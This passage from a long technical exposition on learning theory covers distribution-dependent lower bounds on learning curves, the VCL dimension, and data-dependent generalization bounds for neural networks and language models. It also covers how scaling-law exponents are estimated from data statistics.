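Their counterexample shows that step 2 is essential. Let each rule give label 1 to a single integer, let the integer i ≥ 2 have probability proportional to 1/(i·log²i), and let the target be drawn from the same distribution. Consider a learner that memorises the labels it has seen and predicts 0 on any new integer. Its average error over targets is of order 1/(n·log²n), close to the worst-case rate. But on a target with probability p the error is p(1 − p)^n, which falls exponentially in n. The average at each n comes mostly from targets with probability around 1/n or less, so the targets that contribute most change as n grows. The largest error, about 1/(en), exceeds the average by a factor that grows like log²n.

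Which threshold is hard depends on the learner. Suppose a learner picks the fraction with the smallest denominator that fits the data. If the true threshold is 3/8, only finitely many fractions have a denominator of 8 or less, and the learner errs only if the sample is consistent with one of the wrong ones. Its error therefore falls exponentially with sample size for every threshold that is a fraction, but the theorem guarantees an irrational threshold for which the error falls slowly.

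### Half-spaces, balls and networks

Antos and Lugosi extend the result to any class that can cut r separate curves in the input space at independently chosen points. For half-spaces, the curves can be the segments from 1 to 2 on the D axes. A boundary of the form x₁/a₁ + … + x_D/a_D = 1 crosses the i-th axis at aᵢ, so the D crossing points can be chosen independently. The table gives r for some of their classes.

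| Class in D coordinates | r | Strong lower bound, D = 10 and m = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Half-spaces | D | 5/n |
| Balls | D + 1 | 5.5/n |
| Boxes with sides parallel to the axes | 2D | 10/n |
| Convex polyhedra with m faces | mD | 25/n |
| Networks with one layer of m hidden threshold units | mD | 25/n |

For half-spaces on 784 coordinates, the strong lower bound is 784/(2n) and the distribution-free guarantee is 785/n. So the worst-case rate for these classes does not arise only because the distribution can change with n.

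### The VCL dimension

Counting curves gives a lower bound but doesn't show that the bound is the best possible. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) settled the general case up to constant factors in *Fine-Grained Distribution-Dependent Learning Curves*. They use trees in which every node has w inputs and 2^w branches, one for each labelling of those inputs. As before, each finite path must agree with some rule in the class. The **VCL dimension** is the largest w for which the class has an infinite tree of this kind, or zero if it has no infinite Littlestone tree. It never exceeds v, because the class must shatter the inputs at each node.

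For a class with finite VCL dimension w, they proved two bounds:

- If w is positive, every learner meets a fixed realizable source on which its error is at least w/(100n) at infinitely many n.
- Some learner has, on every realizable source and at every n,

**E[er(ĥₙ)] ≤ 8w/n + C·e^(−cn),**

where C and c depend on the source.

Here the class fixes the linear term and the source affects only the exponential term, whereas in the trichotomy the constant in front of 1/n could depend on the source. As in the linear case of the trichotomy, the learner looks for label patterns that the source never produces. Patterns on w + 1 inputs are enough for every source, because the class has no infinite tree with w + 1 inputs per node. The exponential term accounts for the chance that the learner has not yet found these patterns, and the factor of eight comes from a majority vote.

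Bousquet and colleagues also state the result as a sample size. Reaching error ε with probability 1 − δ takes on the order of w·log(1/δ)/ε examples, provided n also exceeds a "kick-in time" that depends on the source and is unknown in practice. They call the exponential form of the second term somewhat arbitrary. When w is positive, a doubly exponential term would also work, with different constants.

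If the VCL dimension is infinite, no bound of this kind exists, although the rate can still be linear. For example, let block j contain j copies of the interval, each with an independent threshold, and let each rule give label 1 only within one block. One example with label 1 reveals the block, and the error is then at most of order j/n. Every source therefore has a linear bound, but the constant depends on the source and can be arbitrarily large.

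### A class with VC dimension 21 and VCL dimension 1

Suppose the inputs are the interval [0, 1] and 20 extra points. Each rule in the class combines a threshold on the interval with an arbitrary labelling of the extra points. The class shatters the 20 points together with one point of the interval, so v = 21. But a path through an infinite tree can use each extra point only once, because its label is fixed afterwards. After at most 20 nodes, all further inputs must come from the interval, where thresholds cannot shatter two points. The VCL dimension is therefore 1.

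A simple learner memorises the labels of the extra points, predicts 0 on those it has not seen, and cuts the interval at the smallest example with label 1. On the interval, it errs on a fresh input only if that input is the smallest with label 1 among all n + 1, which has probability at most 1/(n + 1). If the extra points have probabilities p₁, …, p₂₀, the total error is at most

1/(n + 1) + Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^n.

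The first term is the same for every source. The second falls exponentially, and the rarest extra point with positive probability determines how fast.

In a numerical example, each extra point has probability 0.001 and label 1, the remaining 0.98 is spread uniformly over the interval, and the threshold is at 1/2. If the learner now cuts midway between the nearest examples, the error on the interval is about 1/(2n). The last column gives the ordinary lower bound for v = 21, which is (v − 1)/(2en).

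| n | Error on extra points | Error on interval | Total | Worst case over all sources is at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.018 | 0.005 | 0.023 | 0.037 |
| 1,000 | 0.0074 | 0.0005 | 0.0079 | 0.0037 |
| 10,000 | 0.0000009 | 0.00005 | 0.000051 | 0.00037 |
| 100,000 | below 10^(−40) | 0.000005 | 0.000005 | 0.000037 |

At n = 1,000, this source is one of the hard ones. By n = 10,000, its error is about a seventh of the ordinary lower bound, and the VC dimension no longer describes its learning curve.

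For half-spaces the two dimensions nearly agree: the VC dimension v is D + 1 and the VCL dimension is D. Bousquet, Moran and colleagues (2022), in an earlier version of the same paper, build the infinite tree geometrically. A half-space through the origin is determined by the direction perpendicular to its boundary. The construction starts with a small patch of directions and takes D − 1 inputs perpendicular to the patch's centre and to one another. Tilting the direction slightly towards or away from each input sets that input's label, so all 2^(D−1) labellings occur within the patch. Each labelling holds throughout some smaller patch, where the construction can be repeated. General half-spaces have one more degree of freedom, which raises the VCL dimension to D.

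### Infinitely many n, but not all n

These theorems allow the error to be much lower between the hard sample sizes, and for some learners it is. Suppose that inputs are uniform on [0, 1] and a learner has a list of preset cuts, spaced 10/n apart. If exactly one preset cut fits the data, the learner uses it, and otherwise it cuts at the midpoint. Each time n doubles, the list shifts through 1,000 steps of about 0.01/n. Every threshold is then very close to a preset cut at some n in each doubling, and the expected error there is about 0.02/n or less, compared with 0.5/n for the midpoint learner. If the steps become finer and the spacing wider, relative to 1/n, as n grows, the error times n gets arbitrarily close to zero at infinitely many n, for every threshold. With uniform inputs, no fixed threshold can therefore keep this modified learner's expected error above a positive constant multiple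 of 1/n at every n.

The learner can't do much better than the worst-case rate at every sample size, though. Antos and Lugosi also studied a learner that predicts each label from the earlier examples. For some fixed thresholds, its expected number of mistakes exceeds about (r/2)·ln(n) at infinitely many n. If the learner also has the guarantee r/n, it can make that many mistakes up to n only if its error is above r/(4j) at sample sizes j that cover about a third of the range from 1 to n on a logarithmic scale. These hard sample sizes are therefore common over some arbitrarily long ranges.

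An earlier paper by Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth had stated a stronger result, that a single source keeps the number of mistakes high at every n. Antos and Lugosi noticed that its proof reversed the quantifiers and showed only that each n has such a source, which may differ with n.

The source in the VCL proof can be hard at far fewer sample sizes. Bousquet and colleagues list the nodes of the tree level by level and give them geometrically decreasing probabilities. The true labels follow one random path. The proof shows that learning is hard when n is large enough to reveal the earlier nodes on the path but too small to reveal the next one. For w = 2, the j-th node has probability 2^(−j), and the corresponding hard sample size is about 2^(j−2). The second level below the root contains nodes 6 to 21, and the third contains nodes 22 to 85. Since the path visits one node per level, the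 proof identifies only two hard sample sizes between 10 and 10^25. Between those two sizes, a learner that knows the tree can have an error far below 1/n.

### Smooth targets

The same question arises in regression, because the bumpy targets behind Stone's rate n^(−2s/(2s+D)) also change with n. A sequence aₙ is an **individual lower rate** if, for every learner, some fixed source in the family keeps the error divided by aₙ from tending to zero. Antos, Györfi and Kohler (2000), in *Lower bounds on the rate of convergence of nonparametric regression estimates*, showed that such rates come arbitrarily close to Stone's. For every positive sequence bₙ that tends to zero, however slowly,

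**bₙ·n^(−2s/(2s+D))**

is an individual lower rate. The exponent is thus the same, and only a slowly vanishing factor separates the two results.

Such a factor can arise from a target with bumps of every width, in which the bumps of width 2^(−i) fill a share of the cube's volume proportional to 1/i². At sample size n, noise hides the signs of the bumps whose width is about n^(−1/(2s+D)). If these bumps filled the cube, they would contribute error at the full minimax rate, but their share of the volume is only of order 1/log²n. For s = 1 and D = 1, this factor changes the slope at n = 1,000,000 from 0.67 to 0.81, and the slope returns towards 0.67 as n increases.

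Some familiar random functions are rough everywhere and at every scale, so this division of the volume isn't needed. Brownian motion, the standard model of diffusion, has paths with smoothness just below 1/2. The lowest squared error achievable from n noisy observations, averaged over paths, falls as n^(−1/2), the minimax rate for s = 1/2 and D = 1.

### Do hard sources resemble real data?

For some classes no source follows the envelope indefinitely, while for others a suitable source keeps returning to it. Whether such sources occur in practice depends on the class, but the 1/n rate does not require a pathological distribution. A threshold with uniform inputs is an ordinary problem, and for any learner at least about a seventh of the possible thresholds are hard in the weaker sense with r/(4n). Cohn and Tesauro's networks also had curves close to 1/n on real-valued inputs, with a target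 not designed to be difficult.

The constructions for richer classes are much less realistic. The half-space source uses vectors with a single nonzero coordinate, unlike any collection of photographs, and the tree source is hard at sample sizes too large to reach in practice. All these sources also need new uncertainty at ever finer scales. If few inputs lie near the boundary between the classes, as in Tomasini and colleagues' model of images, much of that uncertainty has little effect on the error. Digital inputs also limit how fine the scales can get, though reaching that limit may take far more data than any feasible sample contains.

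Bousquet and colleagues' hard distribution of inputs depends only on the class, so the lower bound holds even for a learner that knows the distribution exactly. Unlabelled data therefore cannot improve the rate by more than a constant factor for a class with positive, finite VCL dimension. They note that there are good reasons to think unlabelled data help in some real problems, and leave the conflict open. One possible explanation is that the inputs in those problems carry information about the labels, which the hard distribution was built to exclude.

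Measurements cannot settle the matter directly, because any finite stretch of a learning curve is compatible with a claim about infinitely many n. The strong VC bounds also have the wrong exponent for the image curves that Spigler and colleagues measured, which fell as about n^(−0.4) and n^(−0.1). An individual lower rate for smooth targets can have such an exponent. With s = 1 and D = 18, the rate is n^(−0.1), up to the factor bₙ. This shows that some fixed target produces a curve this slow, but it gives no reason to think that the labels of photographs are such a target.

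## Can a bound calculated from the training sample explain the curve?

Lower bounds that hold at infinitely many n don't help someone who has 60,000 labelled images and wants to understand one learning curve. A data-dependent bound, calculated from those images and the learned rule, might help. Researchers disagree about whether such bounds can explain the learning curves of neural networks, which often have far more parameters than training examples.

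### Three measures of complexity

**Rademacher complexity** measures how well a class can fit random labels on the inputs in the sample. Let labels and predictions be 1 or −1, and let σ₁, …, σₙ be fair coin tosses with the same two values. The complexity is

R = E[max over h in H of (1/n)·Σ σᵢ·h(xᵢ)],

averaged over the coin tosses. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in H satisfies

**er(h) ≤ training error + R + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).**

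R depends on the inputs in the sample. For example, half-spaces on 784 coordinates can fit every labelling of 500 inputs in general position, so R = 1 and the bound is useless. If the 500 inputs lie on a line, half-spaces produce at most 1,000 labellings and R is at most 0.17.

**Margin bounds** use how confidently a rule fits the labels. Suppose a linear classifier predicts the sign of the score w·x. The margin of an example is y(w·x), which is positive when the prediction is correct. If inputs have length at most B and w has length at most W, then for a fixed γ > 0,

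**er ≤ (fraction of the sample with margin below γ) + 2BW/(γ√n) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).**

The number of coordinates doesn't appear in the bound. When BW/γ = 10, the middle term is 0.2 at n = 10,000 and 0.02 at n = 1,000,000. Choosing W and γ after seeing the data adds only a small logarithmic term.

**PAC-Bayes bounds** start from a prior P, a probability distribution over rules that we fix before seeing the data. For a countable class, the proof is a union bound that allows each rule h a failure probability of δ·P(h). Hoeffding's inequality then gives, for all rules at once,

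**er(h) ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/(2n)).**

A rule that fits in a file of b bits can have a prior probability of about 2^(−b), which makes ln(1/P(h)) about 0.69b. With n = 60,000 and δ = 0.05, a file of 1,000 bits gives a bound of 0.076 on the gap, and the bound exceeds 1 once the file has about three bits per training example. A more general version applies to a rule drawn at random from a distribution Q, which may depend on the data. It replaces ln(1/P(h)) with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between Q and P, which measures how much Q differs from the prior P.

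### Networks that fit random labels

Nagarajan (2021), in *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, traces the puzzle of why large networks generalise back to 1990s work by Peter Bartlett and Leo Breiman. The puzzle became famous in 2016, when Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 photographs until it made no training errors, and it did well on new photographs. They then gave every training photograph a random label and trained the same network again. It still reached zero training error, but it did no better than chance on new photographs.

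With ten categories, a guess is wrong 90% of the time. Any bound that uses only the network's design, the images, the training error and n has the same value for the real labels as for the random ones. It must be at least 0.9 to be valid for the random labels, so it is at least 0.9 for the real labels too.

A useful bound must therefore depend on a quantity that differs between the two trained networks. Weight norms looked promising because they tend to be larger after training on random labels. From 2017, several groups derived margin bounds for networks from these norms. The numerator of such a bound typically contains the distance the weights have moved from their random starting values and the product of the layers' spectral norms (a layer's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector).

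### Bounds that grow with the sample

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested how these bounds change with n. They trained fully connected networks with five layers of 1,024 units on MNIST samples of different sizes. They trained on one example at a time and stopped once 99% of the sample had a margin of at least 10, so all the networks fitted their samples about equally well.

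| Quantity | Growth with n | When n grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Test error | n^(−0.43) | falls by a factor of 2.7 |
| Distance from starting weights | at least n^0.4 | rises by a factor of at least 2.5 |
| Product of spectral norms | about n | rises by a factor of 10 |
| **Two margin bounds from 2017** | **at least n^0.68** | **rises by a factor of at least 4.8** |

These bounds have the wrong slope to explain a learning curve. They rise as the sample size n grows, whereas even a crude bound based on counting parameters falls. Each tenfold increase in n multiplies the ratio of the bound to the error by at least 13. A bound with the right slope could help explain the curve even if it were a thousand times too large.

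The problem persisted when Nagarajan and Kolter used a larger γ. The distance from the starting weights also grew when they trained with squared error. They then compared networks trained from the same starting weights on two independent samples. The distance between those networks also grew with n, so measuring from a better centre would not have helped. The bounds improved with larger batches. The measurements are strong evidence against these bounds, but they do not rule out that a better choice of norm would succeed.

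### Reversing the noise

Nagarajan and Kolter's second result concerns every bound based on two-sided uniform convergence, including one designed for a single algorithm and a single source. In a simplified version of their linear example, the label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and one coordinate of the input is the signal 2y/√n, where n is the number of training examples. The other M coordinates are independent normal noise with variance 32/M, and M is much larger than n. The learner starts with all weights at zero and takes one gradient step, which adds yᵢxᵢ to the weights for each training example. The signal weight becomes 2√n, and the noise weights become Σ yᵢzᵢ, where zᵢ is the noise in example i.

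Let n = 1,000 and M = 1,000,000. The table shows y times the score, which is positive when the prediction is correct.

| Input | From the signal | From the noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 4 | about 0 ± 1 | about 4 |
| In the training sample | 4 | about 32 ± 1 | about 36 |
| In the training sample, with its noise reversed | 4 | about −32 ± 1 | about −28 |

The learner mislabels only about four new inputs in 100,000, because their noise is nearly unrelated to the noise in its weights. The weights do contain the noise from each training input, which adds 32 to that input's total. If we reverse the noise in the input, this term becomes −32 and the prediction is wrong, so the learned rule mislabels essentially every example in the reversed sample.

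The reversed sample is as likely as the original because the noise distribution is symmetric. A uniform-convergence bound may fail on a fraction δ of samples, but on the rest it must hold for every rule. With δ = 0.05, the bound holds on both the sample and its reversal for at least 90% of samples. So some rule has a true error near zero but an error of 1 on a sample where the bound holds, which forces the bound to be close to 1. The bound stays close to 1 even if the class is restricted to the rules this learner produces, all of which have tiny true errors.

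The margin bound fails in the same way. The weight vector has length about 6√n, the inputs have length about 5.7, and nearly all training margins exceed 33, so the term 2BW/(γ√n) is about 2 at every sample size.

The source in this example changes with n, since the signal weakens and the number of noise coordinates must grow, so the example does not describe a single learning curve. The same is true of the hard sources in VC lower bounds. But Nagarajan and Kolter also trained a network with 100,000 hidden units on a fixed source, with two classes on concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. They used between about 4,000 and 65,000 training examples, and the test error fell roughly as n^(−1/2). They then moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label. The resulting sample again has the original distribution, but the network misclassified all of it.

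In most places the network's boundary ran between the spheres, but near a training point it bulged far enough to enclose the nearest point on the other sphere. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that large networks generally learn a simple boundary with microscopic irregularities around the training examples. These irregularities barely affect the test error because new inputs rarely land in them.

### One-sided bounds and surrogates

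The gap in the counterexample is harmless, because the error on the reversed sample is far above the true error, and a guarantee only has to exclude samples on which the error is far below it. Nagarajan and Kolter accept that their theorem does not apply to purely one-sided bounds, but reply that existing techniques control both directions. They also show that PAC-Bayes bounds, which usually appear in one-sided form, are nearly vacuous in their settings too. A one-sided bound is easy to prove for the linear example, because every rule in the restricted class has a tiny true error. However, we know this only by calculating the true error directly from the distribution, which makes the uniform bound redundant.

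Their result is also consistent with VC theory. As *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) notes, uniform convergence can be necessary for learning a class under every distribution yet unable to explain how one algorithm performs on one distribution.

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, propose applying uniform convergence to a simpler surrogate g that behaves much like the learned rule ĥ. Writing tr for training error, we have

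er(ĥ) − tr(ĥ) = [er(ĥ) − er(g)] + **[er(g) − tr(g)]** + [tr(g) − tr(ĥ)].

Only the middle difference needs uniform convergence. In one of their examples, each input is a string of bits and the label depends on whether most of the bits are ones. The learner labels every input correctly except the mirror images of its training inputs, which have every bit flipped. With 100 bits and 10,000 examples, its error is below 10^(−26). A sample of mirror images has essentially the same distribution as the original sample, and the learner gets all of it wrong, so uniform convergence fails here too.

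The surrogate replaces some bits of each training input with random ones. This barely changes the error on new inputs or on the training sample, but it makes the surrogate unlikely to err on any particular mirror image. If it replaces 30 of the 100 bits, Negrea and colleagues' theorem bounds the original learner's average error by about 0.0001. If it replaced every bit, the surrogate would no longer depend on the sample and the decomposition would be a tautology, as they acknowledge.

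The reply also covers linear regression with more coordinates than examples, where the surrogate is the rule that the same method would have learned from noise-free labels. Theorists who know the source can therefore still use uniform convergence. Practitioners have no noise-free labels from which to calculate the surrogate, so the reply doesn't solve the problem for data-dependent bounds.

### A bound that follows the slope

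The PAC-Bayes bound of Valle-Pérez and Louis uses a prior over the functions that a network can compute, not over its weights. Random weights give a random function. Let P(S) be the probability that such a function gives the correct label to every example in the training sample S. For a learner that picks a random function from the prior among those that fit the sample, the error is, up to logarithmic terms, at most about

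**ln(1/P(S))/n.**

For a finite class with a uniform prior, P(S) is at least 1/|H| and we recover the familiar ln|H|/n.

This bound can have the right slope because ln(1/P(S)) is approximately the area under the learner's own learning curve. We can write P(S) as a product of n probabilities, where each factor is the chance that a random function fitting the first i labels also gets the next one right. That chance is 1 minus the error at sample size i, so when the errors are small, ln(1/P(S)) is roughly their sum. If the error at size i is A·i^(−β) with β < 1, the sum is about A·n^(1−β)/(1 − β). Dividing by n gives

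A·n^(−β)/(1 − β),

which has the same exponent as the learning curve. The bound is too high by a factor of 1/(1 − β), or about 1.7 for β = 0.4 and 1.1 for β = 0.1. Valle-Pérez and Louis prove that their bound is optimal up to a constant for large samples when the curve follows a power law.

They tested it in more than 1,000 experiments with 19 network designs and five image datasets, at a range of sample sizes. The bound was non-vacuous (below the error of random guessing), and it rose and fell with the difficulty of the dataset, the share of corrupted labels and the design of the network. Its slope also gave estimates of the learning-curve exponents for different datasets. No norm bound in Nagarajan and Kolter's experiments performed nearly as well.

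Estimating P(S) for a real network requires approximations, so Valle-Pérez and Louis regard the bound's rigour in practice as promising but unsettled. The bound also can't capture the effects of a network's width or of the optimiser. If P(S) already contains the area under a learning curve, the bound gives the right exponent largely because that information was an input, which limits what the bound explains. The calculation shows that a random network is much more likely to fit the labels of an easy dataset than a hard one, but it doesn't show which features of the images make those labels likely.

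### Non-vacuous bounds for language models

In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy obtained a non-vacuous bound for a small MNIST network by choosing Q to minimise a PAC-Bayes bound. Their bound applies to a network with random weights drawn from Q, not to the trained network itself. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) raises the same objection to many later results. For example, one bound for the language model LLaMA 2 applies to a version that stores each weight in two bits.

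Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, studied the Pythia models, which have between 70 million and 12 billion parameters. Language models predict the next token, a word or part of a word, and their loss is the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct one. The complexity in the bound is about

c = 0.69·b·(parameters/tokens),

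where b is the number of bits per parameter after compression. In their typical example, b is 3, there are 20 training tokens per parameter and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. The largest term is c times the loss of random guessing, which is about 11. The total gap is at most about 1.8, on top of a training loss of around 2. A bound of 3.8 is far from tight but well below 11.

The models on this frontier grow in proportion to their training data, so c stays constant at a fixed b and the two largest terms in the gap do not shrink. The improvement comes from smaller terms, which reflect how much the loss varies between tokens and how much compression damages the model. Finzi and colleagues therefore also bound the information in a model by the area between its loss curve during training and its final loss, which is close to the area in Valle-Pérez and Louis's bound. If the loss above its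 floor falls as n^(−β), where n is the number of tokens, the complexity falls at the same rate and the gap falls as n^(−β/2). With their value of β = 0.37, doubling the data eventually reduces the gap by about 12%.

Finzi and colleagues say that this does not explain why the complexity is low, since the loss curve could have had another shape. Their results also use a different model at each n, so they do not describe the learning curve of a single learner. The bound concerns new draws of the next token after contexts in the training data, whereas a user will supply new contexts.

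*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) measures complexity by the number of active features in a dictionary of 16,384 or 24,576 features. The table lists its bounds in bits per token.

| Model | Loss on the sample | Bound, n = 32,000 | Bound, n = 200,000 | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 7.37 | 20.11 | 14.84 | 15.62 |
| Gemma-2B | 6.4 | 15.42 | 13.60 | 17.97 |

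The bound drops below random guessing when n, here the size of a calibration sample for a finished model, reaches about 55,000 for GPT-2 Small and 28,000 for Gemma-2B. The loss hardly changes between the two sample sizes, so the bound falls because there is greater certainty about the same model, whereas a learning curve would show a model improving with more data.

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) obtain much tighter values in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters on problems whose answers a program can check. They first trained a large set of adjustable parameters on the task, then trained a second model to imitate the result with a very small update to the original weights. Only the length of that update's description enters the bound. In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database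 queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 percentage points below the second model's accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the original model's.

The penalty for complexity shrinks as 1/√n. With 64 generated answers per problem, the penalty for a 6,000-bit description would be about 7.6 percentage points for the 456,285 mathematics problems and 3.2 points for the 2,544,390 database queries. The 1/√n rate comes from the concentration inequality and does not depend on the exponent of the actual learning curve. Since the prior is centred on the pretrained model, the bound adds no penalty for anything learned in pretraining. It certifies that the fine-tuning generalises, but does not explain why the pretrained model could learn so much from an update that takes so few bits to describe.

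### Why no such bound is tight everywhere

Better proofs cannot close all gaps of this kind. Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, consider any formula that uses the training sample, the learned rule and the class. They prove that if n is at most v/2, no such formula can estimate the true error to within less than about 1/8 for every learner and every realizable distribution.

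To see where the limit comes from, suppose the class shatters v equally likely inputs and the sample leaves at least half of them unseen.

- **A lucky learner.** Coin tosses fix the true labels, and the learner happens to prefer exactly that labelling. It fits the sample and its error is zero.
- **An unlucky learner.** Coin tosses fix the true labels, and separate tosses fix the labels that the learner prefers on unseen inputs. It also fits the sample, but it gets about half of the unseen inputs wrong, so its error is about 1/4 or more.

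In both cases the learned rule is a random labelling that agrees with a random sample. A formula that receives only the sample and the rule therefore gives the same estimate for both, and that estimate is off by at least 1/8 in one of them. An upper bound that is valid for the unlucky learner must be at least about 1/4, which makes it too high by that amount for the lucky one. Gastpar and colleagues show that the problem affects at least 49% of learner-distribution combinations, so it does not depend on a single pathological source.

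Knowing the algorithm makes an accurate estimate of its true error possible in some cases but not all. If an algorithm ignores the data and always outputs the same rule, its training error is an excellent estimate. Algorithms that learn parity rules can be harder to assess. A parity rule labels an input by whether a chosen set of its bits contains an odd number of ones, and any two such rules disagree on exactly half of all inputs. When several fit the sample and the learner picks one, its true error is zero if that rule is the target and 1/2 if another is. An estimate calculated from the sample is the same in both cases, so for an algorithm that learns a suitable subset of the parities, no such estimate can be accurate to within 1/4 on all distributions. Neural networks can learn such subsets with ordinary training methods.

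Gastpar and colleagues acknowledge debate about which published bounds their first theorem covers. The theorem does not contradict Valle-Pérez and Louis's results, since a bound can be tight on photographs and loose on other data. A PAC-Bayes bound is valid for every distribution, but it is small only if the prior favours rules that suit the data source, so the assumption about the data is made in choosing the prior rather than in the theorem.

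### Predicting the error and explaining it

If the aim is only to measure the error, few methods are better than a held-out test set. With 10,000 test examples, the measured error is within 0.014 of the true error with 95% confidence, for any network and any distribution. In the comparison above, 100 held-out examples would be enough to distinguish the lucky learner from the unlucky one. However, the learner cannot train on the held-out examples. Gastpar and colleagues call such a test a post hoc measurement that offers little insight into why an algorithm generalises.

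Nagarajan describes another accurate predictor of test error that needs no extra labels. It is the rate at which two separately trained networks disagree on new inputs. For standard image networks trained on 10,000 examples from CIFAR-10, the disagreement rate was 0.348 and the test error 0.336 when the two networks had different data and starting weights. The method was less accurate on the 100 categories of CIFAR-100, where networks that differed only in the order of their training examples disagreed on 0.588 of inputs and had an error of 0.679.

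A theorem explains why the predictor works. Suppose that whenever a fraction q of the trained networks choose a label, that label is correct with probability q. With two labels, two randomly chosen networks disagree on such an input with probability 2q(1 − q), and a randomly chosen network is wrong with the same probability. The theorem does not explain why the error is 0.336, or why the networks' votes match the true probabilities so well.

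Nagarajan ends with an imagined conversation about what an explanation may use. A pessimist argues that it should use only the training sample, because that is all the learner had, and a bound that uses more may just be a held-out test. An optimist replies that a fact about the distribution can cause good generalisation even if the learner never detected it. The pessimist then considers data that fall into a few tight clusters, one for each class, and argues that pointing to the clusters is not enough, because an explanation must also show how the learner found them from a finite sample.

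They settle on two parts, one deliberate and one fortuitous. The deliberate part is the algorithm's own biases and whatever it inferred about the source from the sample. The fortuitous part is the helpful properties that could not be inferred from the sample. Engineers can try to improve the deliberate part, but the fortuitous part is a feature of the task. Nagarajan leaves open how to decide which properties of real images belong to which part.

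By this standard, the pessimist's rule is too strict for learning curves. The lucky and unlucky learners have the same sample and the same rule, so only a fact about the source accounts for their different errors. A tight bound can still explain almost as little as a test set if its main ingredient is a single number such as P(S) or a file size. It explains more when it relates that number to something we can vary independently, such as the share of corrupted labels. Valle-Pérez and Louis's bound does this for corrupted labels and network design, but for two sets of clean photographs it only attributes the difference between their curves to a difference in P(S).

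## Do data statistics predict the curves of neural networks?

The bound of Valle-Pérez and Louis requires an estimate of P(S), which depends on both the network and its training labels. A more ambitious approach is to calculate the exponent β before training any network, using a simple statistic of the data such as its dimension or how often its parts occur. Most of this work concerns "neural scaling laws", the power laws that relate a network's loss to its number of parameters, the amount of computation or, in the case of learning curves, the number of training examples.

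### Measuring an exponent

For a language model, n is the number of training tokens, and the error is the average log loss per token. Even a perfect model has a positive loss, because text is partly unpredictable. The usual formula is therefore

L(n) = E + B·n^(−β),

where E is the floor, or "irreducible loss".

Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, refitted the published losses of Chinchilla, a family of language models from 2022. If the model is large enough for us to ignore the formula's model-size term, the fit has a floor E = 1.817, a coefficient B = 2,144 and an exponent β = 0.367. This gives a loss of 2.27 at 10 billion tokens and 2.01 at 100 billion. A straight line through these two points on log-log axes has a slope of only −0.05. To recover the exponent, we have to subtract the floor from both losses, which leaves 0.46 and 0.20. Barkeshli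 and colleagues warn that fits without a floor can easily understate exponents by more than a factor of two.

Subtracting the wrong floor also distorts the exponent. If our estimate of E is too high by 0.05, or less than 3%, the same two points give an exponent of 0.44, and if it is too low by 0.05, they give 0.31. The problem gets worse as n grows, because less of the loss lies above the floor.

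The exponent also depends on which part of the curve we fit. When Barkeshli and colleagues fitted each Chinchilla model size separately, most values of β fell between 0.3 and 0.6. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) found in *Skaling* that standard formulas systematically misjudge the loss when data are scarce and when a model trains on far more data than usual. Those formulas treat the effects of model size and data as independent. Adding one exponent that links the two reduced the average percentage error by a factor of 1.5 to 3.

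Some curves don't follow a power law at all. In the database of Yan and colleagues, 27.9% of the curves for multilayer perceptrons, a basic type of neural network, were significantly ill-behaved. Some dropped suddenly, and some had peaks caused by the interaction between sample size and training batch size. Standardising the inputs largely removed these problems, so they were partly artefacts of the set-up. Across all learners, the typical squared error of a fitted power law was more than ten times larger on curves that rose somewhere than on curves that only fell. These were small networks trained on tabular data, so the percentages may not apply to language models. But the database has eight sample sizes per doubling of n, and studies of large networks have far fewer points, so they could easily miss a bump or a bend.

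Even a scaling law that fits well only summarises behaviour, and Zhao cautions that it may not give a complete causal mechanism. The derivations below propose mechanisms, but they are scaling arguments rather than proved bounds. They track powers of n, drop the constants and replace gradual learning with a sharp cut-off. They guarantee nothing about a particular network at a particular n.

### The spacing between examples

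Suppose that the inputs lie on a smooth k-dimensional surface, or manifold, and that the labels contain no noise. Many networks compute functions made of flat pieces. If those pieces roughly join neighbouring examples, the network misses a smooth target by an amount proportional to the square of the spacing, as the Laplace kernel did on the circle. The spacing is now about n^(−1/k), so the squared error is of order

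**n^(−4/k).**

For k = 20, β is 0.2, and halving the error takes 32 times as many examples.

Wang (2026) notes in *Coupled Scaling* that Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan linked intrinsic dimension to the exponent for the number of parameters. The geometry is similar. If a network with N parameters can form about N flat pieces, each piece is about N^(−1/k) wide, and N replaces n in the formula.

The 4 in the exponent comes from the assumed smoothness of the target. For a target of smoothness s, the exponent is 2s/k, as it was for kernels on noiseless data, so measuring k alone does not determine β. The earlier estimates of k give 4/k = 0.27 for MNIST and 0.11 for CIFAR10, compared with measured kernel exponents of 0.4 and 0.1. This comparison isn't a clean test, because class labels are not smooth.

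Barkeshli and colleagues point out that a sequence of discrete tokens has no obvious manifold, so the argument may not apply to language models at all.

### The frequencies of facts

Marcus Hutter's 2021 model of learning uses frequency instead of distance. Its learner memorises facts, as Novikov's does, and the i-th most common fact occurs with probability proportional to i^(−(1+ζ)), for some ζ > 0. The learning curve's exponent can be derived from ζ in two steps.

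1. A sample of n examples probably contains fact i if its probability is above 1/n. The learner therefore knows the facts up to a rank of order n^(1/(1+ζ)).
2. The facts beyond rank r have a total probability of order r^(−ζ). Substituting the rank from step 1 gives an error of order **n^(−ζ/(1+ζ))**.

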